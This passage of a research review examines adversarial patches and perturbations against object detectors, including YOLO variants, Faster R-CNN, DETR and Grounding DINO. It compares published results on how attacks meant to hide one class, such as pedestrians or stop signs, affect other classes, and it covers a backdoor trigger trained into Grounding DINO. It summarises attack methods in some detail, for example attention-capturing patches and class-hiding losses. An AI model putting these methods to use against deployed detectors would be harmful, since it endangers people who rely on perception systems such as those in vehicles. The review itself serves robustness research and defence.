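| Patch side | Share of image | AP of attacked class, per-image patch | AP of attacked class, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 pixels | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
| 75 pixels | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 pixels | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

The smallest patch has a quarter of the area of the largest, but its per-image version did only a ninth as much damage, and its universal version did almost none. A small patch in the corner therefore barely affected detection even of the class it was designed to hide.

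Saha and colleagues also optimised a patch to push objectness below the detector's cut-off, an attack they describe as class-agnostic. The patch touched none of the scored objects, but mean AP still fell by 17.5 points to 58.49. The attack did slightly less damage than the class-specific one and took 2,000 optimisation steps per image instead of 250. If an attacker used this objectness loss to hide pedestrians, distance from the patch would probably not protect cars.

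### Taking the context away

To find out how the patch's influence reaches distant objects, Saha and colleagues changed the detector. In one version, they reduced all filters after the sixteenth layer to 1 by 1. Such a filter combines the features at one position and cannot bring in anything from the positions around it. In another version, they kept the filters but trained the detector to rely less on context. For this gradient-based defence, they calculated how strongly each detection's score depended on the features at every position, scaled these values to sum to one, and added a loss:

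L = − (sum of the scaled values inside the detected box)

The loss is lowest when the score depends only on features inside the box. They also trained a detector on images into which they had pasted objects from other photographs, so that the surroundings became a less reliable clue. They optimised a new set of universal patches against each version:

| Detector | AP, clean | AP, attacked | Loss |
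|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| 1 by 1 filters in the late layers | 59.55 | 59.57 | −0.02 |
| Gradient-based defence | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Trained with pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |

With 1 by 1 filters, the corner patch lowered no class by more than 1.2 points, even though each patch was optimised against the class being measured. Distance thus protected all 20 classes in this network, and it would presumably have protected them from patches aimed at other classes too. However, these filters also lowered AP on clean images by 17 points. The detector evidently relies on some of the information that travels through its late layers, and the patch's influence travels through those layers too.

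The gradient-based defence lowered the score on clean images by less than 1 point and prevented nearly half of the damage. It was less effective against per-image patches, which lowered the defended detector's score by 14.5 points and the ordinary detector's by 20.6. A detector can therefore rely less on context without performing much worse on clean images, but distant patches still did considerable damage in this experiment.

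### Did the corner patch spare the other categories?

Saha and colleagues write that their patch blinds the detector to one category "while not influencing the detections of objects of other categories". Their tables don't support this, because they give AP only for the attacked category. The bus column, for example, gives the AP of buses under patches made to hide buses, but neither the paper nor the supplement gives the AP of cars under those patches. VOC has labels for all 20 classes, so they could have scored the other 19 on the attacked images without making new patches.

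One reason to doubt the claim is that YOLOv2's class probabilities for a box sum to one, so lowering the probability of "person" raises that of other classes. Since the loss did not penalize objectness, some boxes may have stayed in place with a different label, as happened to the car that Hoory and colleagues covered with screens. Each such box would count as a false detection of another class.

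Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) report a replication in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*. They used the same method to optimise a universal corner patch to hide people, and the AP for people fell from 76.13 to 59.47. They then averaged YOLOv2's outputs at each grid position over the test images. The probability of "person" had dropped to nearly zero in about 40 cells, almost a quarter of the image. The patch therefore affected detection well beyond the 16 cells it touched, but people could still be detected in most of the image.

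Objectness also fell around the patch, although Saha and colleagues' method targets only the class probability. A car or a dog near the patch therefore probably became harder to detect too. Labarbarie and colleagues did not measure this directly, because they scored only the detection of people.

The attack also largely failed when the patch's position or the model's weights changed. With the patch in the opposite corner, the AP for people was 75.87, compared with 80.01 on the corresponding clean images. On a YOLOv2 with different weights, it was 75.55. A patch that no longer hides its target would presumably do little harm to other classes either, but this would not make it selective.

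They also tested DPatch, the attack of Liu and colleagues, and Lee and Kolter's patch, with all pixels limited to valid values. Neither was designed to hide only people. The table shows the AP for people, with and without false detections on the patch itself:

| Patch in the corner | AP, all boxes counted | AP, boxes on the patch ignored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13 | 76.13 |
| DPatch | 71.42 | 75.01 |
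| Lee and Kolter | 10.56 | 74.36 |
| Saha and colleagues | 59.36 | 59.47 |

When all boxes are counted, Lee and Kolter's patch causes a large loss in AP, but almost all of it comes from false detections of people on the patch. The AP for real people elsewhere in the image hardly changed. Some of the 42-point fall in mAP that Lee and Kolter reported for YOLOv3 may have the same cause. Labarbarie and colleagues counted boxes with scores as low as 0.0005, so confidence could still have fallen generally without much change in AP.

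A patch optimised to harm all classes can still leave distant objects of one common class almost unaffected. Saha and colleagues' patch did much more damage at a distance because they optimised it to do so.

### Changing only the target's pixels

*Pick-Object-Attack* (Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) most directly measures how location affects other classes. They attacked a Faster R-CNN trained to recognise 1,600 classes in the Visual Genome dataset. For each image, they chose one class and changed only the areas inside boxes that the detector had labelled as that class. The attack succeeded if no box kept the label. Their loss had no term for preserving other detections, so only the restriction to these boxes protected the other objects.

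They attacked either the class the detector was most confident about or the one with the most boxes. In some runs any other label would do, while in others the detector had to report a particular wrong class. For comparison, they also attacked every object at once by changing the whole image:

| Attack | Success rate | mAP of objects outside the changed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident class, any other label | 98.40% | 95.47% |
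| Most frequent class, any other label | 95.30% | 94.20% |
| Most confident class, particular label | 76.97% | 91.97% |
| Most frequent class, particular label | 89.90% | 86.09% |
| All objects, whole image | 79.80% | 0.30% (all objects) |

The other objects lost 4.5 to 13.9 points, compared with 17 under the lens pattern of Zolfi and colleagues, which did have a preservation term. Both evaluations used the detector's own predictions on clean images as ground truth, which may exaggerate the damage.

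Two factors seem to explain the differences between the four restricted attacks. Attacks on the most frequent class, which change more of the image, were associated with more damage to other objects. So were attacks that force a particular label, which required perturbations more than twice as strong. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues point out that the perturbation can also change which regions the first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes, so it can still affect objects outside the changed boxes.

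Captions generated from the detector's output showed a similar pattern. Their word overlap with the captions of the original images was 70 out of 100 after the attack meant to change the most confident class to any other label, compared with 23 after the whole-image attack.

The 0.30% figure for the whole-image attack is a poor comparison because that attack was designed to change every label. A fair control would alter the whole image but target only one class. Without it, we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the location of the changes and how much from targeting only one class.

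The mAP also excludes objects inside the changed boxes. Changing the box around a person also changes the pixels of the person's hat and bag. These are the non-target objects the attack is most likely to affect, but the study does not report how many of them the detector still recognised. The perturbations were also nearly invisible, so unlike a printed patch, they did not cover anything.

### Attacks through a neighbouring object

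An attacker might hide a stop sign from a detector by altering a bench next to it. Li and Shafto tested attacks of this kind on COCO images. They randomly picked two objects that did not overlap, changed the pixels of one and checked whether the detector still found the other. They used 4,000 images for each combination of detector, type of attack and number of steps.

For all five detectors and every type of attack, attacks were more likely to succeed when the changed object was closer to the target, even after Li and Shafto accounted for the changed object's size. Larger changed objects also made success more likely in 14 of the 15 combinations of detector and attack. Objects that the detector had reported with low confidence were easier to hide.

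Li and Shafto then selected favourable cases, in which the hidden object had scored below 0.5, the changed object filled more than a quarter of the image, and the two were less than a quarter of the image's width or height apart. Attacks designed to make one object vanish succeeded in more than 90% of these cases on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD, another one-stage detector.

Another test changed a square region of the image instead of an object. The vanishing attack succeeded almost every time on YOLOv3 and SSD when the square's sides were more than half as long as the image's and the square was less than 5% of the image's length from the object. A square that size covers more than a quarter of the image, far more than most printed patches would.

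These results measure deliberate damage to one chosen object, so they show that a change to one object can hide its neighbour, but not how often this happens by accident. To make an object vanish, Li and Shafto removed it from the list of correct answers and optimised the image towards the remaining list. The other objects were still on that list, so the loss also favoured keeping them detected, much like a preservation term. But Li and Shafto scored only the chosen object, so their results do not show whether the detector still found the others.

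Detectors often rely on pixels outside an object's box. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched COCO images for minimal sets of pixels that are enough for the detector to report an object when everything else is masked. In 62.45% of cases, the set extended beyond the object's box. For a car parked beside a stop sign, some of the pixels outside its box could lie on the sign, where a patch would change them.

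Pixels inside the box still mattered more. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues blurred, shifted or added noise to the important pixels inside the box, YOLOv11 lost the object in 7.8% of cases. It lost the object in 3.3% of cases when they made the same changes to the important pixels outside the box, although the successful changes there altered less than a third as many pixels. On RT-DETR, a transformer detector, both rates were 0.1% or lower. These changes were not optimised, so an adversarial patch in the same places could have a larger effect.

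### When every position can draw on the patch

The argument from effective receptive fields applies to convolutions, but not to a transformer's attention, which is not limited to nearby positions. For each position, the network scores how relevant all the positions are and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

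If an image has 625 positions with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.16%. If a patch raises the score of its own position by 10, that position gets 97%, and the other 624 share the remaining 3%. A car's position then receives hardly any information from the car itself through this step, however far it is from the patch, because the formula does not include distance.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, exploited this in DETR. They placed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels near the top left corner, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image. An ordinary loss pushed all detections towards "no object", and an additional attention loss raised the score of one position under the patch. The mAP values below are for 100 COCO images and leave out boxes that lie mostly on the patch:

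| DETR model | Clean | Ordinary loss | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer backbone | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 |
| 50-layer backbone, finer feature map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 |
| 101-layer backbone | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 |
| 101-layer backbone, finer feature map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 |

On the third model, the patch removed nearly all detections. The attention loss alone, with no term for the detector's output, lowered mAP to 2.05. The smallest per-image patch of Saha and colleagues covered more than twice the share of the image but lowered the attacked class's score by only 2.3 points on YOLOv2.

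*Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) comes to the opposite conclusion about DETR, reporting that an adversarial sticker that overlaps no object does not affect the accuracy of other detections. The sticker did attract attention, but apparently not enough to change those detections. The results probably differ because Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patches to take over the attention of as many positions as possible.

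Their attack aimed to suppress all classes. Diverting attention seems unsuitable for hiding only one class, because it cuts off information about everything in the image. An attacker who wants to hide a single class might use a milder loss, but no one has measured how such a patch would affect the other classes in DETR.

### Patches on people and vehicles

A patch placed on the object it is meant to hide should do less harm to other classes, because it can be small. Yuan and Zhang's default patch covers 20% of its object. On a pedestrian with a 60 by 160 pixel box, that is 1,920 pixels, or 1.1% of a 416 by 416 image. This is slightly smaller than the smallest universal corner patch, which lowered the AP of its own target class by only 0.4 points. A patch optimised to hide its wearer is unlikely to do more harm than that to distant objects by accident, at least on YOLOv2.

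Objects close to the wearer are at greater risk. A patch on a person's chest may cover a tie or a handbag, both COCO classes. Even an unoptimised patch can hide an object it covers, as Wu and colleagues' grey control patch did. The person may also be riding a bicycle or standing in front of a car, so many candidate boxes contain parts of both the person and the vehicle.

No one seems to have published measurements of how patches worn by people or fixed to vehicles affect the detection of non-target classes. Thys and colleagues measured only the detection of people. *FCA* (2021) covers a whole car with an adversarial texture and measures only the detection of that car. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) compares such textures on six detectors under real sunlight, shadow and dim light, but reports only the AP for cars. *Breaking the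 Illusion* (2024) evaluates patches on a particular object by the detector's confidence in that object. Yuan and Zhang also evaluate their hiding attacks only on the attacked object.

Distance also does not protect other classes from false detections. In *FCA*, the detector labeled some of the camouflaged cars as another category. If a detector reports a car as a boat, its precision for boats falls, however far away the nearest real boat is.

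Yuan and Zhang report their results separately for different camera distances and angles, because an average over all views can hide where an attack works. An evaluator could similarly group non-target objects by their distance from the patch, with a separate group for those that overlap it, and compare each group's miss rate with its miss rate under a control patch. If most of the damage is close to the patch, an average over the whole image will make it look negligible.

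### Where the protection ends

The strictest evidence that distance can protect objects comes from defences with mathematical guarantees. *DetectorGuard* (2021) proves that, for 28.6% of the objects in PASCAL VOC, no patch of the permitted size placed far from the object can hide it from the defended system. The figure assumes that the underlying detector makes no mistakes on clean images. The other objects are not necessarily vulnerable, because the guarantee must cover every possible patch at every permitted position.

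*ObjectSeeker* (2022) presents a defence that relies more directly on distance. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each blacked out on one side of a straight line. If the detector finds the car in a copy that contains no part of the patch, the patch cannot have influenced that detection. This works best when a line can pass between the patch and the car. If the patch lies on the car, every copy without the patch also lacks part of the car.

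Distance from the patch usually lowers the risk to other objects, but an ordinary detector doesn't guarantee that it will still detect them. If a small patch on a stop sign is optimised only to hide the sign from a convolutional detector, the detector will probably still find a car on the far side of the image. It is more likely to miss a pedestrian beside the signpost, especially if the patch is large or the detector was already unsure about the pedestrian. It may miss a cyclist whose image overlaps the patch just because the patch covers too much of the bicycle. If the attack lowers objectness over a wide area or draws a transformer's attention to the patch, the detector may miss even the distant car.

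## Which classes suffer and whether the detector's design matters

Two objects at the same distance from a patch may be affected differently if they belong to different classes. An average over the non-target classes doesn't show such differences. The lens pattern of Zolfi and colleagues lowered the AP of the seven non-target classes by an average of 17.3 points. Each class may have lost about 17 points, or one may have lost all 100 while the other six lost 3.5 each. In the radio attack on drone detectors, an average loss of 18 points on YOLOv8 could mean that one of the three other drones lost 54 points and the other two lost nothing. Neither study published separate results for each non-target class.

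### Possible reasons for uneven damage

Visual similarity to the target may help determine which other classes suffer. An attack that lowers the target's score should also lower the scores of other classes, especially those whose weights overlap most with the target's, so an attack on trucks should harm buses more than traffic lights. Similar classes may also attract more false detections, since a network that no longer detects a bicycle may detect a motorbike in its place. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* includes an example in which a patch changed YOLO's top label from bicycle, at a confidence of 0.95, to motorbike, at 0.36. In another example, however, a patch changed the label from boat (0.91) to cat (0.92), which look nothing alike.

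Classes that often appear with the target may also suffer more, because a detector can use one object as evidence for another. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used information about which objects tend to appear together, and their relative positions and sizes, to plan relabelling attacks. This raised the success rate on black-box detectors by up to 20 percentage points over earlier methods. Context therefore seems to influence whether an attack works, but the result doesn't show whether hiding one object, such as a surfer, makes the detector miss a related one, such as a surfboard.

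*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) provides a measure that could help test this. It counts how often each pair of classes appears together in the PASCAL VOC training images and converts the counts into conditional probabilities. If 30 of 100 images with a horse also contain a person, the probability of a person given a horse is 0.3. An evaluator could compare these probabilities with how much the detection of each class worsens under an attack on horses, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

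Some classes may also suffer more because the detector is less confident about them on clean images. If an attack lowers all scores by 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector loses an object that scored 0.55 and keeps one that scored 0.95. Li and Shafto found that low-confidence objects were easier to hide, but they attacked those objects deliberately and did not compare classes. Small objects and classes with few training examples also often have low scores. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare, for example, small and large objects detected with equal confidence.

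### Which classes are easiest to hide

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compared five COCO classes that matter for driving. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with one universal perturbation per class. Each perturbation covered the whole image, and its loss included only the region proposals the detector had assigned to the attacked class. They used only images from the detector's training set in which the detector found at least one object of that class before the attack, at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

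They then ranked the classes by how well detection held up as they made the perturbation stronger or optimised it for longer. Rank 1 is the most resilient:

| Class | Training samples | Rank, stronger perturbation | Rank, longer optimisation (images) | Rank, longer optimisation (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 64,115 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 12,251 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Truck | 6,127 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
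| Traffic light | 4,139 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stop sign | 1,734 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

People were the hardest to hide in every comparison. The least resilient class was the stop sign when the perturbation grew stronger and the truck when the optimisation ran longer. The stop sign's rank ranged between second and last, so its vulnerability depends heavily on how it is measured. Teli and Oh give more weight to the ranking by strength, because people can see stronger perturbations more easily.

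That ranking nearly matches the order of the classes by number of training samples, with only trucks and traffic lights swapped. A random order would match at least this closely in 5 of 120 cases. This somewhat supports the idea that rare classes are more fragile, but the rankings by length of optimisation fit it less well. Teli and Oh left the reasons for the ranking to future work.

The way the study measured success may also have made people and cars seem harder to hide than they were. One measure is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the other is the average number of objects it finds per image. Photographs often contain several people but only one stop sign. Suppose an attack hides each object with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The detector will still find something in 20% of images with one stop sign, but in 67% of images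 with five people. People would then seem much harder to hide than stop signs, even though the attack was equally likely to hide each person and each sign.

The ranking describes how easily an attacker can hide each class on purpose. It does not measure how the attack on stop signs affected detection of people, cars, trucks or traffic lights. COCO has labels for all five classes, so testing each of the five perturbations on the other four classes could have produced 20 such measurements. Teli and Oh remark that a single universal perturbation can make the detector miss objects of all categories except people in most images. If they mean that one perturbation hid several classes at once, they observed a severe effect on other classes. They may only mean that one perturbation per class was enough for most images of that class, and they give no figures that show which reading is correct.

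A class that resists deliberate attacks does not necessarily resist accidental damage from attacks on other classes. For example, an attack on stop signs could disturb the features the detector uses for people more than those it uses for trucks.

### Patches made for one class and placed on another

The patches that Wu and colleagues made for people, horses and buses provide the most detailed values for individual classes. The person patch's average additional effect on the other 19 VOC classes, 11.7 points compared with the grey control, hides very different effects:

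| Objects under the patch | Clean | Grey patch | Person patch | Horse patch | Bus patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 |
| People | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Cows | 83.3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 25.7 |
| Sheep | 76.7 | 18.7 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Cars | 86.5 | 19.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Trains | 80.1 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Bicycles | 82.2 | 19.0 | 14.6 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
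| Motorbikes | 81.4 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Aeroplanes | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Compared with the grey patch, the person patch lowered AP by a further 49.4 points for televisions and 30.3 for people. AP for aeroplanes fell by only 1 more point, but the grey patch had already reduced it to 3.0. The large drop for televisions may be partly an effect of using the grey patch as the control. On a television, the patch looks rather like a switched-off screen, which could explain why the detector still found most televisions with it.

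Wu and colleagues' explanation that people appear together with most other classes only partly fits the values for individual classes. Bicycles and motorbikes often have riders, but they lost less than a quarter of the AP they had under the grey patch, while cows lost more than nine tenths. However, the horse and bus patches each lowered AP for people by 19.8 points more than the grey patch did, possibly because the training images included riders and passengers and the loss covers all objects in an image. People were therefore among the classes that lost most to patches made for another class, although they were the most resilient class in Teli and Oh's ranking.

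There is little sign that visual similarity mattered. The bus patch lowered AP for buses by 8.5 points more than the grey control patch did, but the difference was only 4.0 points for cars and 2.1 for trains. The horse patch lowered AP for cows by 2.6 points more than the control, but it was no better than the control at hiding horses, so its results are weak evidence about animals that resemble them. For nine of the 19 classes other than horses, AP was higher with the horse patch than with the control.

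These results are relevant to collateral damage whenever a perturbation meant for one class also falls on objects of another. A pattern on the lens can always do this, and a printed patch does it when objects overlap, as a horse and its rider do.

### Objectness, separate class scores and region proposals

The detector's design could affect how much all classes suffer or which ones do. An attack that lowers the shared objectness score of YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 should impair detection across classes wherever it acts. YOLOv8 and later versions have only class scores, so they should lose fewer objects of other classes.

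The drone experiments don't support a simple version of this idea, because detection of other classes suffered most on YOLOv8 and least on YOLOv9, with YOLOv5 in between. Neither YOLOv8 nor YOLOv9 has an objectness score, so something else must explain the difference between them. The attack's loss used the target class's score, and a different loss might have exploited objectness more.

In Faster R-CNN, an attack that suppresses region proposals should reduce detection of every class in the area it affects, while one that changes only the second stage's class scores should affect other classes less. How selective a given loss is can therefore depend on the detector. Wu and colleagues lowered "any object" scores on two-stage detectors but person scores on one-stage detectors, so patches optimised on the one-stage detectors should affect other classes less. The comparison across 20 classes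 can't confirm this, because it gives only one set of results for each patch.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested five detectors on COCO with patches that had been optimised to fool image classifiers. They also added random noise to the patched images. The last two columns follow from their mAP values:

| Detector | Clean mAP | Patch | Patch and noise | Share lost, patch | Share lost, patch and noise |
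|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 9% | 43% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 9% | 57% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 8% | 33% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 8% | 49% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 9% | 44% |

With the patch alone, all five detectors lost almost the same share of their mAP, whether or not they used region proposals. Since the patches were not made for detectors, much of this loss could come from covering part of the image, but the experiment had no control patch to test this. With noise added, YOLOv8 lost the largest share and YOLOv9 the smallest, as in the drone experiments. This may mean that some models are less sensitive to disturbances of any kind, in which case a lower non-target loss on YOLOv9 would have little to do with how it separates classes. The YOLOv9 model also started from a much higher mAP, so it may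 be a larger or better-trained network.

Kumar and Agarwal report only overall mAP, and their patches do not aim to hide a particular class, so they did not measure how hiding one class affects the others. Much other recent work concerns a single class. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests patches on seven detectors, and its patches lower YOLOv9's mAP on INRIA to 6.95%. That dataset has labels only for people, so this result does not measure the effect on other classes.

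### Transformers

DETR's attention is global, so one would expect an attack on one object to affect other objects, even distant ones, more easily than in a convolutional detector.

Many newer transformers instead use deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few locations that the network chooses. This should limit how far a patch's influence spreads. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) explain that a single patch can no longer capture the attention of every position, because no location is read by all of them. An earlier attack they describe therefore needed two patches. The first redirected the attention of nearby positions to a pattern in the second.

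Recent experiments show that both kinds of attention are vulnerable to perturbations of the whole image. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve transformers by lowering the confidence of every correct box and label. In a second version, they tried to make all objects vanish. Jayasundara and colleagues left the detector's output out of the loss. They located the positions inside every box with a confidence above 0.5 and changed the image until attention at those positions approached a useless pattern, such as equal attention to everything.

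All three attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range and took ten steps. The table gives mAP on COCO:

| Detector | Clean | Yahn and colleagues | Same, vanishing version | Jayasundara and colleagues, equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, 50-layer backbone | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DINO, 50-layer backbone | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L backbone | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
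| DINO, EVA backbone | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | not tested |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | not tested |

DINO is a later relative of DETR that uses deformable attention. Random noise of the same strength barely affected either detector, leaving mAP at 39.9 for DETR and 56.2 for DINO with the Swin-L backbone, so the collapse comes from optimising the perturbation. Jayasundara and colleagues reduced DINO's mAP to 1.44 with a different target pattern, which reversed the order of the attention weights.

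DETA and AlignDETR seem far more robust than the others under the general attack but lose that advantage under the vanishing version, so ranking designs by a single attack can be misleading. Yahn and colleagues reduced the mAP of YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN to below 3% on PASCAL VOC. An attack on all objects that brings every design close to zero can't show which design would best preserve detection of the other classes when only one is attacked.

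Both studies attack all objects and report overall mAP, so neither measured how hiding one class affects detection of the others. The method of Jayasundara and colleagues would suit such a test because it already selects the positions whose attention it disturbs. Researchers could select only positions inside one class's boxes and then measure detection of the other classes. If disturbing attention only at stop signs also made the detector miss cars, that would be good evidence that global attention spreads damage between classes. Repeating the test on DINO would show whether deformable attention limits this spread.

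Yahn and colleagues report that the objects that survived their attack were most often the main subject of the image, such as a person. This fits Teli and Oh's finding that people are hard to hide, but Yahn and colleagues give no counts by class, and the pattern may partly reflect that people are the most common objects in COCO. In one failed case, the attack concentrated on a distant person and produced many false detections there. In another, it missed a fire hydrant.

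*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) also does not separate target from non-target classes, because it counts any incorrect class as a successful attack.

RF-DETR, a recent detector based on DINO, may be harder to fool with a patch. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested it with patches designed to hide people. Its AP for people was 72.74 under attack, compared with 36.99 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. They don't report RF-DETR's AP without an attack, so how far it fell is unknown. They also scored only people, so the effect on other classes is unknown.

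### Classes named by text

Open-vocabulary detectors search an image for whatever object names the user types, such as "cat. dog. horse.", instead of using a fixed list of classes. In Grounding DINO, one network turns the image into features and another turns the names into lists of numbers called embeddings. The detector scores each candidate object for each class by its similarity to the embedding of the class name.

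The embeddings replace the fixed class weights of an ordinary detector. An attack that makes a candidate less similar to "bus" should also make it less similar to "coach" or "truck" if the embeddings of those words are close to that of "bus". The attack could therefore harm detection of classes whose names are close in meaning, as well as classes that look alike. This prediction is only approximate for Grounding DINO, which mixes text and image information before it computes the scores. The non-target classes also depend on what the user types, so a measurement of collateral damage applies only to a particular list of names.

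In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) study an attacker who adapts Grounding DINO to a user's dataset and trains in a hidden response to a small patch, the trigger. In one version, the attacker trains the detector to miss objects of a chosen class that carry the trigger. On a dataset of vehicles, the AP of that class fell from 83.47 to 6.83 when the trigger was present, while on aerial drone images it fell only from 39.80 to 35.15. These results cover only the target class, so they do not measure damage to other classes. Like other backdoor results, they are also weak evidence about attacks on unmodified detectors.

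In another version, the trigger should make the detector label other vehicles as buses. This worked for 79% of them when the prompt contained the word "Bus". Raj and Arora then changed only the wording and tested the same model again:

| Name in the prompt | Vehicles labelled as buses | mAP without trigger | mAP with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 79% | 64.9 | 15.1 |
| Buses | 71% | 64.0 | 24.3 |
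| Omnibus | 49% | 63.5 | 30.3 |
| A Bus | 4% | 62.9 | 29.4 |

With "A Bus", the intended relabelling almost stopped, but the trigger still reduced the detector's mAP by more than half. The trigger was only a tenth as wide and high as the box of the object it was on, so it is unlikely to have simply hidden the vehicles from view. Some vehicles may have kept a false "bus" label with a confidence below 0.5, which would lower mAP without counting as a success. Others may have received a different wrong label or none at all. Results for each class would help to distinguish these cases, but the overall mAP shows that an attack can fail at its stated aim and still make detection considerably worse.
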